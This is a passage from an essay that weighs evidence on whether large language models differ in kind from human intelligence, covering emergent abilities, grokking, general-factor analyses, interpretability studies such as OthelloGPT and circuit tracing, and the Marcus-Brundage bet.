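LLMs allow a more direct test, because developers train the same design at many sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero. Scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. Prompting models to write out intermediate steps helped only the largest ones.

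One of their examples bears on claims about missing mechanisms. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google then trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same design with about three times as many adjustable numbers, and it did better than chance. The lack of improvement across GPT-3's sizes therefore didn't mean that larger models of this design would also fail.

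Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps usually come from the way researchers score the answers. The arithmetic is the same as for long Tower of Hanoi puzzles. A model that gets each token right with probability p gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L, if errors are independent. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

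| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens, on average | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

Accuracy per token rises by 15 points from each row to the next, and the number of wrong tokens falls just as steadily. But the last step raises the share of exactly right answers from about 11% to about 60%, while the first step barely changes it. On a test with 100 questions, the first model would probably score zero rather than 0.1%, which would make the later rise look even more abrupt.

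Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect. A model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability and no credit otherwise. With two options, raising the right one's probability from 49% to 51% moves the model from no credit to full credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance improved smoothly with size when they measured how far each answer was from the correct string of digits instead of requiring an exact match. When they kept the exact match but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-bench, the large collection of tests that Marcus had cited, two of the 39 scoring rules, exact matching and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared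 when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answers.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that exact matching can hide gradual improvement. On six tasks, the models' loss improved while their scores stayed near chance. But the researchers thought this explanation was incomplete, and later work partly supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by training loss instead of size. On exam questions in English and Chinese, even the Brier score and the probability of the right answer hardly improved until the loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that in small models, several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly and at the same time.

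Performance on exam questions stays nearly flat up to a certain point, then starts to rise without a sudden jump. This pattern is compatible with the smooth scaling laws for average loss, since one ability has little effect on the average. It also means that, even with smoother scoring, researchers cannot always predict what a larger model will do. For many purposes, all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate. Someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from a model that gets eight digits out of ten right, so the jump in useful answers is real even if the progress behind it was gradual.

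### Abrupt results from gradual changes

A phenomenon called grokking shows how complicated the contrast can be. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic tables with some entries left out. One network learned nearly all of its training examples within 1,000 steps but showed almost no sign of getting the missing entries right until about 100,000 steps. It then improved rapidly and eventually got nearly all of them. A researcher who stopped at 10,000 steps would have been right that the network had only memorized its examples, but would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't learn to do more.

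In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network added whole numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Without being programmed to, the network had learned to represent each number as angles on circles and to add two numbers by combining their angles with the rules of trigonometry.

Nanda and colleagues knew the network's general method for doing the sums, so they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. After the network had memorized the examples, the general method developed gradually over several thousand passes through the data, while accuracy on new sums stayed poor. Training included a penalty for large weights, which favoured the general method because memorizing takes larger weights. Accuracy on new sums rose sharply only as training removed what the network had memorized.

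So the test results changed abruptly, while the network's internal workings changed gradually. The network also switched methods, from something like a lookup table to a procedure that works for every pair of numbers. People who argue that memorizing and reasoning differ in kind are right about these two methods, but more of the same training was enough to take the network from one to the other.

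Grokking gives some support to both sides. Believers in a threshold can cite it as a case where the parts of a general method formed unnoticed and then began to determine the network's answers. It also shows that someone with the right internal measurement could have predicted the change. Both lessons come from tiny networks trained for a very long time on the same few thousand examples, with a single correct rule to find. Common sense has no such rule, and nobody has a comparable measurement for it.

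### Whether models improve at everything together

If intelligence is one quantity, a model that is better at one test should usually be better at the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying quantities that would account for the correlations between tests. In people, the first factor usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores.

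For LLMs, the share is typically higher. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found 65.6% for 591 models and 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models and 10 tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, though up to two further factors were larger than chance would produce. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives 90% for 19 models on five tests.

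These percentages are not directly comparable, partly because they depend on the number of tests. If every pair of n tests has the same correlation r, the first factor's share is

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With five unrelated tests, r is 0 and the first factor still gets 20%. With 12 unrelated tests, it gets about 8%.

The samples also differ, because people who take an intelligence test all have human brains, while the models range from early, weak ones to the best of their time. Similarly, speed, safety and comfort would be strongly correlated across cars from the past hundred years because later cars are better in all three, although no single part of a car produces them all. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* allows for this by removing the improvement that a model's release date predicts. The average correlation between the five tests is then 0.71 and the first factor's share is 77%.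 Much of the common factor therefore remains, but models released at the same time can still differ in size and training data quality, which affect every test.

A strong common factor is good evidence that developers don't improve LLMs one narrow skill at a time. It doesn't show that one mechanism produces all the skills, since tests that draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities will also be correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the factor partly as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. Ilić and Gignac thought it might reflect achievement (what a model has learned) more than intelligence.

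Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every model lacks. It works from differences between models, so a test on which they all score zero gives it nothing to analyze. This limits its use for judging whether machine intelligence differs in kind, because claims that it does are usually about something missing from all models.

Nobody seems to have run such an analysis on the four markers. The closest evidence comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which compared eight benchmarks and found that all 28 pairs were positively correlated. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.96, and the weakest was between WinoGrande, the large test based on Winograd schemas, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Progress in common sense may therefore be less closely connected to progress in mathematical reasoning than is typical for the abilities tested, but some of the correlations rest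 on very few models, and many WinoGrande questions are flawed.

The common factor may also be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 64% for those released after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Training a model to reason at length could well improve its mathematics more than its general knowledge. But the later figure comes from only four models, too few to confirm a change.

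### One number for capability

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch assumes that each model has one level of capability and each benchmark one level of difficulty, and that a model's expected score depends on the gap between them, much as in Recht and colleagues' model of skill and image difficulty. This lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks, which is useful because new benchmarks replace those that have become too easy.

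GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the record rose five times, by 0.8 to 3.2 points each time. Each score is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, so no single increase stands out as a leap.

Gradual progress would look like this, but the index is badly suited to finding thresholds, because a sudden gain on one benchmark out of many would hardly move it. It also cannot show that capability has only one dimension, since the calculation assumes that it does.

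### An uneven profile

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and many colleagues, including Gary Marcus, compared models with people rather than with one another. They define artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among narrower tasks. People use the best available tests to judge whether a model can do each task.

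| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This unevenness is compatible with a strong common factor. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, as a common factor would predict, but its gains ranged from 0 to 7 points. Neither model could store new long-term memories, and factor analysis misses shared gaps of this kind.

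Some of the points are debatable. Both models got full marks on common sense, which counts for 2 of the 10 points for general knowledge. But the sample questions include what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, which is much easier than BrainBench's question about returning a rental car. The profile also leaves out autonomous agency, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, so it only partly covers the four markers.

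The total depends on the equal weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable. Leaving out memory storage would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 63%. They also warn that the total could mislead, since a system might score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system could count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) considers averages that penalize weak abilities more heavily. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 therefore scores 57% if strong abilities can fully make up for weak ones, as in the ordinary average, but zero under the geometric mean.

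In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI still gave the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published profile is well behind the leading models. It nevertheless helps explain why people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test.

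*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* proposes describing intelligence along many dimensions instead of on a single scale, with people, animals and machines each strong in different ones. This describes the profile of abilities better than one total does. But many dimensions do not by themselves make a difference in kind, because a machine could still improve along each of them.

Long-term memory storage is the most plausible exception in the table. GPT-5 scored far above GPT-4 in mathematics, but its score here remained zero because developers normally stop changing a model's weights before people use it. More training before release cannot teach a model what its user will tell it next week. Developers compensate by giving models longer inputs or searchable notes. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these a poor substitute over days or weeks, and suggest adding a component that keeps adjusting the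 weights as the model gains experience. This would change the model's design, as Marcus would expect, though it need not involve the symbols he has in mind.

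## What test results can show about the process behind them

Researchers can explain GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories because they know how the model is built. For most abilities, they have only a model's answers, and critics argue that answers alone can't reveal how the model arrived at them.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known version of this argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers with unlimited time who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. A simple machine stores the list. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the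 fourth sentence of one of them.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, though that process need not be human. He would still call Martians intelligent if they talked and traded with us but turned out to think quite differently. He claims only that at least one sort of process, looking up stored replies, doesn't count. Legg and Hutter would disagree, since their measure gives a lookup table full credit for the rewards it collects.

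One objection is that the list would be impossibly long. Block roughly estimates that it would contain 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, not making a claim about real machines.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could physically sustain. English at a normal speaking rate carries about 16.7 bits of information per second, so each second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A machine with N bits of storage can therefore last at most

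t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds

Shieber generously assumed that the machine fills the universe and stores one bit in every Planck volume, a space far smaller than any atom. Its storage capacity, N, is then about 2^610 bits, and it lasts less than 37 seconds. Lasting an hour would require about 2^60,000 bits. Making the universe ten times wider adds 0.6 seconds, and allowing for the time signals take to cross the machine reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre lasts less than six seconds.

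Both arguments succeed, because they answer different questions. Block shows that intelligence doesn't consist in giving sensible replies, and Shieber shows that such replies can still be good evidence of it. By Shieber's formula, an LLM with ten trillion adjustable 16-bit numbers could store a lookup table for less than three seconds of conversation, so a chatbot that converses sensibly for an hour must be computing its replies rather than looking up whole conversations. But many computations could produce the same replies, and some may be much narrower than they look. Block suggests that a modest list combined with tricks like ELIZA's might already do as well as many people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation.

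### Pigeons and news ratings

In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland gave pigeons food for pecking at photographs with people in them. The pigeons learned to do this even with photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the experiment to argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour, since sorting photographs correctly does not show that a pigeon can reason flexibly about people.

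Memorizing which pictures brought food cannot explain how the pigeons did on the new photographs. The birds may have recognized people as such, or relied only on a face, an outline or some other shortcut. Testing them on altered photographs, for example with the faces hidden, could help show which.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues take their main evidence about LLMs from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025). In that study, Loru, Nudo and colleagues asked six models to rate 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable, then compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites by published standards. The models identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on reliable sites, and two models wrongly rated about a third of them unreliable. The models also made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites than with other reliable sites.

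To compare methods, Loru and colleagues had 50 Italian volunteers and programs running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same steps. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at a site's home page and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The volunteers and the model both ranked factual accuracy first. The model also usually ranked ownership transparency (whether a site names its owners and funders) in its top three, while the volunteers often ranked it last and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

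Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe this as models matching human verdicts using different criteria, but that combines two separate comparisons. The models' verdicts matched those of the experts, while their criteria differed from those of volunteers, whose verdicts bore almost no relation to the experts'. Professional fact-checkers also consider who owns a site, so on this point the model was closer to the experts than the volunteers were. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that people often withheld judgement when the evidence was poor, but each volunteer was asked for a yes or a no, and the main article reports nothing about withheld judgements.

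Another result in the study gives better evidence about process. When Loru and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash only a site's web address, its F1 score, which combines two sorts of accuracy and has a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.86 to 0.78. The model was evidently relying heavily on what it had already learned about each outlet, and much less on the page. But people also judge a familiar newspaper by its name, so this doesn't establish a difference in kind. In Scientific American, one of the researchers claims that models match human answers "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning", which is a much stronger claim than these results support. The model ranked its criteria before it had seen any page, so the ranking shows which criteria it listed as important rather than how it reached its verdicts.

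### A board inside a network

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a more definite claim about what is inside LLMs, which is that they complete patterns and do not form beliefs or models of the world. Researchers can check a claim like this by examining a network's internal activity. The clearest example comes from a small network that learned the board game Othello.

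In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line, so the legal moves depend on the whole arrangement of discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network of the same general design as GPT to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games. The network received only lists of moves, with no board and no rules, but its top prediction was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained another network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It still made almost no illegal predictions in games with that opening, so it had not simply memorized the games.

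Li and colleagues used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. After each move, the network's activity in a given layer is a list of 512 numbers. A probe is a small separate program trained to work out some fact from this list, such as whether a particular square is black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time. Similar probes trained on a network with random weights were wrong about 26% of the time, so the best probes' accuracy depended partly on what the network had learned.

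A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Researchers test for use by intervening, as Li and colleagues did when they adjusted the network's activity until a probe read one disc as the opposite colour, without changing the list of moves. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, whereas it would have kept predicting the same moves if it made no use of its internal board. Judged against the altered board, its predictions averaged about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 without the intervention. The intervention worked even for arrangements of discs that could never occur in a real game.

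Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network represented the board more simply than Li's team had thought. A linear probe, which only multiplies each number in the network's activity by a weight and adds the results, worked very well when trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black. Nanda's team could then flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding one fixed list of numbers to its activity.

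This internal board is close to what Marcus calls a cognitive model. It records what is on each square, and the network updates it and uses it to choose moves, although nobody built it in. So training on sequences can produce a world model, at least for a game with a small board and exact rules. But a 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argues that the network works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a few squares, instead of one general procedure for flipping discs. A network can therefore record the board accurately even if its method for doing so is patchy.

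### Good predictions without the map or the law

Other networks predict well without having recovered the structure behind their data. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks did not learn the street map, but a researcher might have concluded that they had, because they nearly always gave legal turns and could find valid routes between new pairs of places.

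Vafa and colleagues checked this with two tests. If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, a network with a map should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different junctions, it should distinguish them by which continuations are possible. The networks often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted one network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets.

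The missing map mattered when a network had to take detours. Forcing them on about 1% of turns reduced one network's valid routes from nearly all to about two thirds. A network trained on random wandering coped much better than one trained on the shortest routes, presumably because it had seen more of the city's less-used streets. In the same tests on Othello, a network trained on random legal games did almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games did badly. So whether a network recovers the structure depends heavily on its training examples, and good predictions on ordinary cases don't show whether it has.

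In 2025, Vafa and colleagues did a similar experiment with physics. They trained a network on millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' orbits very accurately. Then they trained it a little more, to predict the forces on the planets. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have needed few examples, since the law gives the force directly from the masses and the distance. But the network predicted the forces poorly, and the formulas that best fit its predictions were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

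This is good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law, but not that it had learned only a list of cases. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and he too would have failed a test on gravitational force. The network may have learned a different regularity that holds only for orbits. That would still be a serious limitation, because much of the value of Newton's law is that it also applies to tides and falling apples.

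### How an LLM adds and writes a rhyme

Full-sized LLMs are much harder to examine than these small networks, but researchers at Anthropic made some progress in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a partial substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku out of units that each tend to respond to one recognizable idea, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". They traced how these units affected one another, then checked their findings by intervening in the original model.

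One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that units for Texas became active first and helped to produce the answer, "Austin". When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the model had combined two facts, as reasoning requires, rather than recalling a memorized answer.

Another prompt gave the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before writing any of the second line, the model activated units for "rabbit", and it then wrote a line that led up to that word. Suppressing those units made it end the line with "habit" instead. The model planned ahead in this case, although people had often inferred from LLMs' token-by-token writing that they can't.

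To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of units to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school textbook method of carrying the one. A model's account of its own method can therefore be wrong, as people's accounts of their own reasons often are. This is another reason to be cautious about Gemini's stated criteria for news sites.

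These methods have large gaps. The Anthropic team reported getting satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out much of what the model was doing. Work on more recent models is mostly at an early stage. In 2026, Arghal and colleagues found a rough map of a maze in a small reasoning model. Their finding suggests that such representations also occur outside toy networks, but it does not show how detailed they are in the leading models or how often those models rely on them.

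### Whether people would pass the same tests

Comparisons with people can also go wrong by treating every failure of a machine as a lack of ability. In a well-known example from the study of child language, a boy called his toy fish a "fis" but objected when an adult called it that. He knew the word but could not yet pronounce it. Psychologists call what someone knows their competence and what they do their performance.

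The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that researchers should give people and machines similar constraints before concluding that their abilities differ. For instance, some image classifiers confidently label patterns that look like television static as objects. These labels are weaker evidence of a difference from human vision than they seem, because a classifier has to choose one of its labels and can't answer "static". Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people such images and asked them to guess which of two labels a machine had chosen. People guessed right about three quarters of the time, so they could evidently see some of what the machine was responding to.

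In an article on anthropocentric bias, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf write that one mistake researchers make about LLMs is to overlook obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a limit on the length of an answer. A study of deeply nested sentences had given people instructions and practice but had given models neither. When Andrew Lampinen later gave a model a few examples, it did better than the people had.

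Their second mistake is to dismiss a method because people don't use it. If Claude's way of adding gives the right answer for any pair of numbers, calling it fake arithmetic because it doesn't carry the one would be the kind of chauvinism that Block rejected in the case of the Martians. If it works only for small numbers, the right objection is that it is narrow.

People also fail simple tests of reasoning. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule, and only about one in ten gives the right answer, A and 7. Most people do well if the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, although the logic is the same. If a model's score changed this much with the subject matter, some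 critics would say it was matching patterns.

The critics' best answer is that people and machines make different mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do worse whenever the right answer is unlikely text, even if the task has a definite procedure. They tested GPT-4 on a simple code that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 deciphered the message 51% of the time when it was a likely sentence and 13% when it was not. A careful person who decodes one letter at a time has much less need to guess the message.

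McCoy and colleagues used how developers train the model to predict which questions would be hard for it, so their results are better evidence about process than a low score alone. When they tested OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, it did far better on the unlikely messages than earlier models had, though it still made more mistakes on them than on likely ones. People and models also share some errors. For example, both are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. Differences in error are therefore evidence of different mechanisms, but these mechanisms overlap, and further training has changed some of them.

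### Predictions made in advance

Anyone can explain a result afterwards to fit their own view. If a model fails a test, a critic can say that it lacks a world model, and if it passes, that the test did not require one. Defenders can blame every failure on the prompt. Predictions with a date and agreed terms make such explanations harder.

Sceptics have mostly been wrong in such predictions about the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, as did Todd by his own account, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

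*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Marcus and Brundage, which is the most relevant prediction about general intelligence. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Besides the films, games, legal briefs, proofs and prize-winning works mentioned earlier, the tasks include answering questions about new novels, writing obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

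A panel that both men accept will judge the results. Each task may use about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. They also made the proof task easier after mathematicians raised concerns. A system now has to convert 20 out of 20 suitable papers from different fields, using only results that software libraries already contain or that it can reach with limited extra reading.

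Three of the ten tasks are the prize-winning works, so Brundage needs AI to do at least one of them even if it does the other seven. He could therefore lose the bet even if AI reached a level that nearly everyone would call generally intelligent. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts, scored this as correct and said that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. As of September 2026, Marcus knew of no task that had been completed, and the panel can still decide after the deadline.

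Some results from 2026 come close to parts of the bet. In the MirrorCode test, reported in the newsletter Import AI (2026), models have to rebuild a program without seeing its source code or using the web. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251, and METR and Epoch AI estimate that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. But models in this test can run the original program to see what it should do, which gives them a much more exact guide than a non-expert's description. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that the same model completed the game *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps. That game came out in the 1990s and has many published guides, whereas the bet requires success at almost any new game within hours.

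The bet tests what AI can do, so even a clear result would not settle how the AI does it. A win for Brundage, for example, would not show whether the system used symbols. Anyone making a prediction about process has to specify which failure a missing mechanism would cause. Someone who thinks a model has no map of a city can predict that closing a few streets will ruin its directions, while someone who thinks it has one can predict that it will find another route.
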